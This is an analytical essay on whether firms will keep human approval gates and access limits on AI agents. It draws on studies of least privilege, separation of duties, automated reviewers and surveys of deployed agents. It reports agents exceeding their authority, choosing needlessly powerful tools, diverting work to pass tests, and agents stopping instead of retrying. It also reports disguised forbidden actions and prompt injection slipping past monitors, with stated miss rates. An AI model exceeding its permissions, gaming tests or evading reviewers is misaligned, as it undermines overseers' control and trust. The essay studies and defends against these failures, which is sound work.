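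The calculator is a poor comparison for much of what agents do, though. A sum has one right answer, but whether to refund an angry customer or restart a server during a sale depends partly on what the company wants. Agents can also do damage that a calculator can't, such as deleting a database. Fagan also accepts that companies still give managers discretion because nobody can foresee every change in circumstances. And the directors need some way to know that the software is better. A tax authority or a court will eventually settle many disputed returns, but it may never be clear whether a corporate strategy was right.

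Firms could also have good reason to keep a gate long after they stop paying people to staff it. Suppose an automated reviewer costs 5 cents per action and catches 60% of harmful actions. If a harmful action costs $500, the automated reviewer is worth having as long as at least one action in 6,000 is harmful, compared with one in 80 for the human reviewer in the earlier example. The gate would still reduce harm, but people would learn less about what their agents do unless someone also read the logs.

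The 60% catch rate may be optimistic if the reviewer and the agent are similar models. Catalini and colleagues warn that such models would share blind spots, so the reviewer would approve the mistakes the agent is likely to make. If the reviewer caught only 10% of those mistakes, the firm would see few alarms and might conclude that its agents were doing well.

### Rivals and other people's losses

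*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand substantial control to AI, and might become uncompetitive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that the pressure reinforces itself, because once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up, and people lose control through small decisions that each save some time or money.

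A firm doesn't need a rival to have a reason to drop a useful gate. If customers or other companies bear half the loss, the $5 gate that prevents $8 of loss saves the firm only $4. The full costs per action, with 2% of actions harmful, are:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Review | $5 | $0 |
| Loss to the firm | $1 | $5 |
| Loss to others | $1 | $5 |
| Total for the firm | $6 | $5 |
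| Total for everyone | $7 | $10 |

The firm gains $1 per action by dropping the gate, and everyone together loses $3.

Competition makes this worse for a firm that wants to keep the gate on principle, since its rivals can charge $1 less. But if each firm bore the whole loss from its mistakes, a firm with the gate would have costs of $7 and a firm without it $10, so the firm without it would lose business. The pressure to drop a worthwhile gate therefore depends heavily on who pays for mistakes. It also depends on when they pay, because a firm that saves $5 today and faces a rare disaster in six years can undercut its rivals until then.

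Competition on speed is a separate reason for firms to drop limits. A ten-minute wait for approval costs each firm little if every firm imposes it, but if one firm starts answering immediately, customers leave the others. Suppose these lost sales raise the cost of an approval gate from $5 to $9 per action. A firm would then drop a gate that prevents $8 of loss per action, even if it bore all of that loss itself. Most of the extra $4 is not a loss to society, because the customers who leave are still served elsewhere.

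*Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes a similar arms race, in which each user of AI raises the standard that others have to meet, so everyone uses more AI than they would if they could all agree to use less. Knowing about the problem may not help. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate more than is best for them jointly, even though each can see that laid-off workers have less to spend. The harm in that model is lost demand, but firms could also know that they were all losing oversight and still not stop.

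On the other hand, a firm can lose business by trusting its AI too soon. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who use AI and divide their limited time between doing each project well and taking on more projects. A better model always raises their total output if they judge the AI correctly. But if they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over a certain range a better model lowers their output and can deepen the firm's losses. Qi and Wang mention the payments company Klarna, which publicized that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents and later brought people back, stressing empathy and service quality. A company has a reason to reverse course when bad service drives away its own customers, but much less reason when the mistakes mostly hurt other people.

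In theory, markets can also restrain the agents themselves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divert computing power from useful work to things their owners didn't ask for, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When agents everywhere do this, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Agents whose goals include profit then divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms at once, and each investor treats that risk as fixed. In the model, welfare can rise if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Increasing verification without changing capacity may not help, because wages rise when all firms verify more, which partly offsets the benefit.

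The best test of the view that firms will drop the limits is whether they keep requiring human approval for actions whose risks stay the same. The view is wrong about any firm that keeps paying people to approve the same actions, with the same permissions, for years after agents have become reliable enough that approval costs more than it saves and rivals let agents act without it. The test is strongest where no law requires approval and outsiders bear much of the loss, because firms should drop approval there first if the view is right. It would also count against the view if firms hired reviewers as fast as their agents' output grew. Firms may give agents less autonomy than the models can handle, which Anthropic calls a deployment overhang, simply because they are slow to change, so that gap alone wouldn't disprove the view. A fall in human approvals wouldn't prove the view right if firms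 had replaced them with automated reviewers or narrower permissions.

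## The case that better access control removes the trade-off

Engineers who work on access control argue that limits on agents block so much useful work because the limits are coarse. A company that fears its server agent will delete a database may make the agent read-only, which also stops it from restarting a program or rolling back a faulty release. If the company could forbid only the deletion, it would be nearly as safe and the agent could do much more useful work. The company would also have less reason to drop the limit later, because a rival without such a narrow limit would have almost no advantage.

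The principle of *least privilege* is much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder defined it in 1975 as the rule that every program should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Wu, Wang and colleagues, *SkillScope*, 2026). The rule limits the damage from both mistakes and break-ins, because neither a faulty program nor someone who takes control of it can use access that the program doesn't have.

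### Why agents strain the rule

A payroll program reads the same tables and makes the same kinds of payment every month, so an administrator can list its permissions once. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that has to find out why a checkout page is slow. The agent may need only memory readings, or it may also need the release history and then permission to roll a release back. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a company grants authority while the agent's plan is still incomplete. They add that what the agent reads can inform its decisions without authorizing anything. If it finds a customer's address in a document, for example, it still needs separate approval to send the customer's file there. Approvals also go out of date, as when a user changes their mind after the agent has queued a message.

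*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines excess authority as any action outside the smallest set of actions needed for the user's request. The paper acknowledges that often nobody knows that set in advance.

Many systems grant agents too much access instead of working out what they need. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agents are authorized once per session to use every tool on the connected servers. The traditional way to work out who needs what access is to study past assignments, but a new agent has none. *PRISM* instead proposes that engineers remove tools and test whether the agent can still finish the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the dilemma that remains. Broad access helps the agent finish but includes unneeded permissions that an attacker can exploit through prompt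 injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the agent reads). Access estimated for each task can be too narrow or too broad.

The engineers' answer therefore depends on whether a company can match limits closely to what each task needs and save more than it spends doing so.

### Fitting access to the task

A company can restrict an agent that handles refunds in three ways. Tool rules can let it issue refunds but not close accounts. Argument rules, which cover the details that go with each use of a tool, can limit refunds to $100 and to the card that paid. Data rules can let it read the record of the customer who wrote in but not send that record to anyone else. Each rule blocks some harmful actions and leaves almost all the useful ones.

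Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the system should check each use of a tool when it happens, because a valid login shows who is asking but not whether the user authorized that particular action. They also note that such checks leave open how to limit the combined effect of many individually acceptable actions; for example, a $100 cap on each refund doesn't prevent a thousand wrong refunds.

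Ji and colleagues built such a system, SEAgent. It labels every agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves between them, and then blocks each action, allows it or asks the user. None of the attacks in their tests succeeded, and in separate tests of ordinary work a protected agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. IsolateGPT, an earlier and coarser design that isolates tools from one another, reduced task success by up to 34% and, on tasks that needed several tools, wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases. But Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its authority only when an outsider manipulates it, so their results are little evidence of how SEAgent would handle an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

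The best evidence that firms can lose useful work without gaining tighter control comes from *Ajar* (2026), which measured five defenses on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks such as banking and messaging. Two of the defenses left almost the same amount of unnecessary authority open, with scores that differed by less than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. However, the defense that refused the most actions its tasks legitimately needed was also one of the tightest, so a company that wants very strict control still faces the trade-off.

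Wu and colleagues compared a coarse limit with a fine one. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download so that an agent can do a new job. One real skill tracks a user's working hours. When the user asks for a chart of the past week, the skill also has the agent collect the user's command history and send the report to an outside messaging account. The researchers' software checked 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590, nearly one in ten, did something the user's request didn't authorize or need.

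To decide whether an action is necessary, the software runs the task with and without it, and a language model judges whether the run without it still does what the user asked. The researchers then tested two remedies on skills with excess actions. One was to delete the action from the skill, and the other was to allow it only under a condition, such as sending a report outside only if the user asks. After deletion, agents could complete 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (57.8%). With conditions, they completed all 249, and occurrences of excess actions fell from 472 to 54, a drop of 88.6%.

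Deletion did so badly because the same action is often excessive for one request and necessary for another. But many of the conditions are only sentences in the skill's instructions, which the agent's model has to interpret and follow, and the remaining 54 cases occurred partly because agents overlooked them. To guarantee a condition, a company would have to enforce it outside the model, where "only if the user asked" is harder to express as a rule.

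### Keeping the agent from approving itself

In accounting, the person who requests a payment usually can't also approve it, a rule called separation of duties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to an agent that can run commands and change files on a computer.

The system has four parts. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate checks it against a file of 17 rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor, which has control of the machine, runs only what the gate has passed. An auditor reviews the records on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The gate is an ordinary program, so it treats the same action the same way whichever model drafted it. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once, so the agent can't get approval for one thing and do another.

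Jing tested versions of the system on 313 cases in September 2026. They included 54 ordinary tasks and 117 working attempts to get a forbidden action past the controls in disguise:

| Setup | Disguised actions that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple policy gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four parts | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four parts and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

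The gate and the other parts cut successful attempts by more than two-thirds without refusing any ordinary tasks. The sandbox made the last large cut, but it also refused six ordinary tasks. Jing attributes these refusals to the gate allowing the agent to write in places where the sandbox didn't. If a company widened the sandbox to match the gate, the agent might be able to complete many of those tasks, but the company would have to check that the sandbox still stopped as many attempts.

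With only 54 ordinary tasks, the true refusal rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing counts any request for a person's approval as approved, which overstates the harm for a company whose reviewers refuse some requests but leaves out the time agents spend waiting for an answer. The bottom row relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox, 7.6% took effect. That was almost the same share as in the simulation, but the actions that took effect weren't the same ones.

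Telling a model to be careful prevented far less harm than enforcing rules outside the model. Jing instructed three models to require approval before anything dangerous, and they let 78.1% of the dangerous operations through. The strictest of the three still allowed 89.8% of the disguised actions, although it failed to carry out only one of 30 ordinary tasks. The external rules blocked more useful work than that.

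CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, splits the work between two models. As Jing describes it, one handles only trusted instructions, the other handles untrusted data such as incoming emails, and an interpreter enforces rules on what each piece of data may be used for. An email can then supply a date for a meeting but can't add a payment to the plan. This separation should reduce task completion mainly on requests such as "do whatever my manager asks in this message", because the model with the authority to act doesn't see the message. Another defense, Task Shield, checks whether each action serves the user's goal. Jing reports that on AgentDojo it let 2.07% of attacks succeed and completed 69.79% of tasks.

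### Training a model to use less authority

An agent that stays within its permissions can still choose a needlessly powerful way to do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database. Every tool can do the job, but each ordinary one fails the first time with a temporary error. Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios.

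General safety training doesn't reliably stop models from making needlessly powerful choices. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9 to 6.7, but its rate of needlessly powerful choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the problem worked better, cutting the rate for another Qwen model from 64.9% to 27.0%, while scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than one point.

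Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks in which it could run commands and use outside services. They scored each action on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the system, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. For each kind,

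excess = the larger of (authority used − authority needed) and 0

An agent asked only to suggest a bug fix doesn't need authority to change files, so if it edits the file, it has exceeded its authority even if the fix is right. The training rewarded agents for finishing tasks and penalized them for exceeding their authority. It also penalized attempts that the system blocked, because the agent had still requested authority it didn't need.

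In August 2026, Tu and Tu reported that training raised a model's safe success rate from 64.36% to 98.48% over 2,896 attempts at 500 new tasks. An attempt counts as a safe success if the model finishes the task with proper evidence and stays within its authority. Most of the improvement came from finishing more tasks. The trained model had 988 more safe successes than the original, but only 109 fewer cases in which it finished a task by exceeding its authority. Those cases fell from 4.56% of attempts to 0.79%, while the share of attempts in which it finished the task at all rose from about 69% to 99%.

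So in this test the company would lose no useful work by restraining the agent, and would gain a lot. But Tu and Tu chose the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run scored 97.6%, the other two about 86%, and the untrained model 61.7%. The restraint also didn't carry over by itself to Yang and colleagues' scenarios. With the standard instructions, the trained model made needlessly powerful choices there 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. After 400 more training tasks, half modeled on those scenarios, the rate fell to 38.1% and the model completed slightly more of the scenarios. A company could therefore expect training to help mostly in situations like the ones it trained for. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission gates and sandboxes as well.

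A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added labels such as "administer, cost 9/10" to the tools in the same 544 scenarios and tested eight models in October 2026. With labels alone, the models often still chose a powerful tool, but only after each ordinary one had failed once. Adding an instruction to use the least authority had a larger effect. With both, one large Qwen model completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but its overall completion rate fell from 96.0% to 90.4%.

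The same test shows why it is misleading to report only the harm avoided. Without any labels or special instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios, one of the best results. But it completed only 19.9% of them, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and stopped to report the problem. Some companies would want it to stop there, but a company that wanted the work done would need a person to retry a tool that would have worked the second time.

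### An automated reviewer

Some actions are too varied for fixed rules. Whether an agent may delete a branch (a separate line of work on a program's code) depends on whose branch it is and what the user asked for. A person can judge that, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the requests they saw and paid less attention over time. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a separate model allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

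Most actions never reach the reviewer. The system lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the user's project, since the user can inspect and undo those edits. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go through up to two stages of review. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. The system therefore uses step-by-step reasoning, which is slower and takes more compute, for only a small share of actions.

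The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one can't sway the decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a person.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On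 1,000 artificial attempts to leak confidential data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The rule for approval gates can show whether the second stage is a good bargain, once it includes the cost of needless blocks. A reviewer pays when

q × p × L > c + f × (1 − p) × v

Here f is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, and v is the cost of each needless block. As before, q is the catch rate, p the chance of harm, L the loss from it and c the cost of a review. Suppose L is $500, c is 5 cents and v is $20. The first stage alone, with q at 0.934 and f at 0.085, pays for itself if at least one action in about 270 is harmful. The full two-stage reviewer, with q at 0.83 and f at 0.004, pays for itself if at least one action in about 3,200 is harmful. A company can therefore keep the two-stage reviewer long after agents have become too reliable to justify the first stage alone. But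 if more than about 3% of actions are harmful, the company would do better with only the first stage.

Anthropic says an agent usually only has to retry after a needless block, which would make v much lower than $20 and the second stage less valuable. But 850 needless blocks in 10,000 actions would reach the 20-block limit repeatedly, and a person would have to step in each time.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. These mistakes are partly due to unclear requests. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which ran three coding agents on 372 tasks each, found that automated checkers do better when someone states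 what the agent is authorized to act on. A firm could require people to write more precise requests, though that takes some of their time too.

Outside tests have found higher miss rates. Tu and Tu cite one in which the reviewer missed as many as 81% of harmful actions and 36.8% of all actions fell outside what it checks. The gap between 17% and 81% probably owes much to which cases were tested, so a company can't infer its own miss rate from either number. Anthropic describes the reviewer as much safer than no checks, arguably worse than a person who considers every action carefully, and no substitute for such a person on critical systems. Real reviewers may not always be that careful.

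### Somebody has to write the rules

Such precise control takes work, because someone has to set the $100 refund limit, label the databases, and revise the rules when the company adds a tool. Zhou and Zhang list what each kind of control depends on, including rules that match what the company intended, accurate labels, and a correct understanding of what each tool does. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because people have to configure each new capability.

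Mistakes in the rules can be hard to notice. Jing's tests found four defects in the system that the design review had missed. One made part of the gate refuse every request, so the system looked stricter when it was broken. A company that judged its controls by how much they refuse would have mistaken this defect for an improvement.

This objection is strongest for small deployments. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a year on rules that let it stop asking people to approve a certain class of action, and each approval used to cost $5. The rules pay for themselves at 10,000 actions a year, or about 40 per working day. Beyond that, their cost per action keeps falling as the company adds agents, whereas human approval costs the same each time. Software can also do some of the work. Wu and colleagues' system needed about 47,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) to analyze and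 restrict each skill, and a marketplace would need to do this only once for each version.

Access rules also can't remove a danger that is part of the task. Even under least privilege, an agent that moves a live database to a new server needs enough access to destroy it. For such tasks, the company's remaining options are to keep tested backups, require a person's approval, or not use an agent.

### When nobody knows what the task needs

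The tests tend to leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out how much authority a task needs. Tu and Tu gave every task a reviewed statement of the authority it needs, and Yang and colleagues made sure that the less powerful tools were always enough. Companies usually haven't worked this out, which is why least privilege is difficult for agents. Wu and colleagues come closer to addressing this, since their software determines what a task needs by running it with and without an action. But the software also generated the tasks, and a customer may ask for something unlike any of them.

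Results can also vary between runs. *Ajar* found that a defense can leave different amounts of unnecessary authority open each time it runs on identical input, although the defenses rank much the same. When Jing gave each case to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A company that tests a model-based control only once could easily get a lucky result.

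It makes sense, then, to let ordinary programs decide whatever they can. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect who is allowed to ask for what, supports having a program enforce the refusals it can check. It also concludes that model training must reduce failures on properly authorized requests. Fixed rules can't prevent those failures, because the model itself is failing to do work that the rules allow.

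For the kinds of harm these tests cover, the evidence mostly supports the engineers. Finer limits repeatedly preserved much more work than coarse ones at a similar level of safety. The claim that no useful work need be lost is less convincing, since the strictest controls in several tests still refused things people legitimately wanted.

### Safer without being clearer

Companies also limit agents so that people can understand what the agents do, and access control helps with only part of that. People can read an agent's permission list before it starts. If a refund agent has no access to payroll, an investigator can rule it out at once when payroll records change. But the investigator can't tell from the list why the agent refunded one customer and turned down another.

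A record of each action helps more, if it is complete. Jing's system recorded every step when one process at a time wrote to its log. When two processes wrote at once, 9.66% of the records were lost without warning, and with eight, 31.32% were lost. Jing fixed the fault, but each entry then took about four and a half times as long to write. A company that runs many agents at once could lose records in the same way without noticing.

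Training a model to use less authority gives people nothing new to inspect. The agent takes fewer excessive actions, but a manager has to run tests to find out whether that effect has lasted.

The automated reviewer may even leave people knowing less about what the agent does. Someone who answers approval requests gets a rough idea of the agent's work, even if they approve nearly everything. In Anthropic's system, most refusals go to the agent, and the person hears of trouble only after several of them. The reviewer also has limited information, because it doesn't see the results the agent gets from its tools. It can't tell, for example, whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this weakness in exchange for better protection against hidden instructions.

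A company can recover some of this knowledge by having people read a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed. At $5 per reading, checking one action in 50 costs an average of 10 cents per action, compared with five cents for the reviewer. That is still far cheaper than having people approve every action, but they would see the sampled actions only after the agent had taken them.

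## How tightly firms restrict agents, and why

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how commonly firms limit agents. They studied agents in use between April and November 2025, interviewing 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and collecting 306 valid responses to an online survey of people who build agents. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

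Pan and colleagues found their first teams through contacts at large technology companies, and recruited others through professional networks and events about agents, so the sample leans toward teams that had put an agent into use and were willing to talk about it. Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies supported the work with gifts, and some of the researchers work for IBM or the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures are best used as a baseline for 2025.

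### Ten steps or fewer

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for ten steps or fewer before they needed a user's input, and 47% ran for four or fewer. Only 60 people answered this question, so even among similar systems, the true share that run for ten steps or fewer could easily be from 56% to 79%.

A low number of steps doesn't always mean that someone set a cap. The question was how many steps "can execute autonomously until user input is required", and an agent that looks up an order and drafts a reply may have finished after three. The possible answers to a follow-up question about what determines the number included the difficulty of the problem and the unpredictability of the agent's planning, as well as preset limits. Some teams that do set caps told interviewers they do it to keep response times down, which has little to do with oversight. So 68% is better read as an upper limit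 on the share of agents that people deliberately stop within ten steps.

The interviews are stronger evidence that teams restrict agents on purpose. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a structured workflow, though some workflows had more than 20 subtasks. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Three kept agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. One of these three teams has an agent that converts old code to a newer version, tests the result in a copy of the real system, and merges it only after automated checks pass.

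One team put a layer of substitute commands between the agent and the live system, so the agent never deals with the system's inner workings. Another gave its agent the same permissions as whoever was using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Agents that serve outside customers had especially tight limits, such as a fixed order of actions, a short list of documents they could search, and human approval at critical steps.

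Most of these teams could tolerate delays in an agent's work. In the survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Some teams said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. If a nurse won't read an insurance summary until the afternoon, a pause in the morning makes almost no difference. In the rule for approval gates, c is then little more than the reviewer's time. Delays matter more for firms whose agents talk to customers on the phone, and two of the interviewed teams were struggling to make voice agents fast enough.

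Prototypes and research systems in the same survey could run for more steps than deployed agents. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams tighten control when they deploy. But they compared different systems at a single point in time, so simple, bounded agents may instead be more likely to be deployed.

### What the logs show

How people use an agent may differ from how its builders say they designed it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of actual use, with data from late 2025 to early 2026. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service other companies use to build products on its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. A Claude model then read each call in context and classified it.

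By this count, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked Claude's classifications, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. This can happen when an agent moderates a forum, because it handles messages from people who aren't supervising it. The figures could also miss some oversight, since a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. And a person can be involved in a task without having approved a particular action.

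The study doesn't report how many irreversible actions had no human involved, the number that matters most for oversight. The sample contained about 8,000 irreversible calls. If people were absent from those as often as from the rest, about 2,200 had no human involved. If customers reserve approval for actions they can't undo, the number could be close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that people give agents less freedom when more is at stake. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. It says the scores are useful for comparing actions but are not precise.

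People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may bring the harder tasks. If complex tasks also produce more mistakes, people are most involved in the tasks where mistakes are least common. But a mistake in a simple task can do more harm, since a one-line edit to a payment system can cause real damage, while a compiler that doesn't work can be thrown away.

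The sample also counts actions, so busy agents dominate it. An agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times, and one that issues a single refund counts once. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work before using it. Because the 73% is a share of actions, it can't be used to confirm the similar 68% that Pan and colleagues found, which is a share of systems.

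### Longer runs and the deployment overhang

Anthropic knows more about Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions. It measured the length of each turn, which is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

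People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they wanted all along. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly signs of people steering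 the work, and are weaker evidence of whether anyone is watching for danger.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 12% were to get a password or other access it lacked, and 11% were to ask for approval or confirmation. A firm that counted only its own approval gates would miss these pauses, and a new model could change how often they happen even if nobody at the firm chose that change.

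Anthropic has two main pieces of evidence for a deployment overhang, in which people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, so people seem to have been gradually using more of an ability the models already had. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

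Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this figure directly with the 45 minutes. The five hours are the time a person would need, while the 45 minutes are how long the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for a success rate of 50%, so a firm that won't let an agent do such tasks unsupervised isn't wasting much of the agent's ability.

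Turn length is a poor measure of restriction. A spelling correction takes a few seconds however much freedom the agent has, and a faster model has shorter turns with the same autonomy. The staff figures are more convincing because they show better results with less intervention, but Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well and their tasks are nearly all programming. It is reasonable to believe that some overhang existed in early 2026, but the study doesn't show how large it was or whether it existed in the back offices of banks and insurers.

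### What firms told the 2026 surveys

Larger surveys from 2026 seem to contradict one another. *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (2026), by the analyst firm HFS Research in partnership with the IT services company Infosys, describes agents as largely confined to safe, scripted work. But *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most organizations let AI do things that used to need a person's approval. Those results come from the security company Illumio, which surveyed people in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

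In a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne for the consultancy Avanade, more than half of managers said their AI could act without routine review (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The fourth survey is about access. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) compiled it for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

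| Survey | Who answered | What the main figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFS Research and Infosys | 505 decision-makers at Global 2000 companies | Firms whose most advanced agent does one task or follows multi-step logic | 60% |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Firms that let AI decide or do things that needed human approval a year earlier | 70% |
| Avanade and Vanson Bourne | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Managers whose AI acts within set rules without routine review, or completes processes with no approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
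| EMA and Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees | Firms that give agents only the access they need | 33% |

Every sponsor sells something that its findings make more attractive. Infosys helps companies redesign their processes, and the report recommends that they do so. Illumio sells software that contains breaches, and Cequence sells controls on what agents do. These interests probably influenced which questions people were asked and which answers became headlines, though they don't make the answers false.

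The HFS headline needs the most care because the survey asked what agents can do, which is different from what firms allow. A firm may have a simple agent because it bought a simple one. HFS asked what best describes "the current capability of your most advanced AI agent". Of the respondents, 29% said it executes one task, and 31% said it handles multi-step logic, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. HFS added these together and called them "simple, rules-based tasks". Infosys went further in its summary and contrasted them with autonomous decision-making. But neither answer mentioned rules, and an agent can carry out several steps of an invoice process with a good deal of freedom.

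HFS also asked how comfortable companies were with letting agents use sensitive data, and the answers are better evidence of restriction. Of those who answered, 53% said they allowed it only under clear rules and for particular uses, 26% allowed limited access with strict oversight, 8% actively restricted it, and only 12% trusted agents with such data in general. By respondents' accounts, nearly nine in ten of these very large companies limited agents' access to sensitive data in early 2026.

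### Why both headlines can be true

A firm can confine an agent and still let it act without approval. Suppose a retailer's agent refunds customers without asking anyone, but can't pay out more than $100 or open any system outside customer service. In the HFS survey, the retailer would say that its agent works in a single department, as 24% did, while another 30% said theirs handled a single task or process. In the Illumio survey, it would say that AI now does something that needed approval a year ago. The retailer's two answers are consistent because the tight permissions make it safe to drop the approval.

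The surveys also count firms, which makes autonomy look more common than it is among agents. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, more than 43% of the organizations in the EMA survey ran between six and 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20. For example, 100 firms could each have 20 agents, with one agent in 70 of the firms acting without approval and every other agent needing approval for everything. A survey of firms would find that 70% let AI act without approval, although only 3.5% of agents do. If those agents each took 100 actions a day, because they never wait for approval, and the others each took five, 42% of all actions would happen without approval. Accurate studies of the same firms could therefore report very different figures, depending on whether they count firms, agents or actions.

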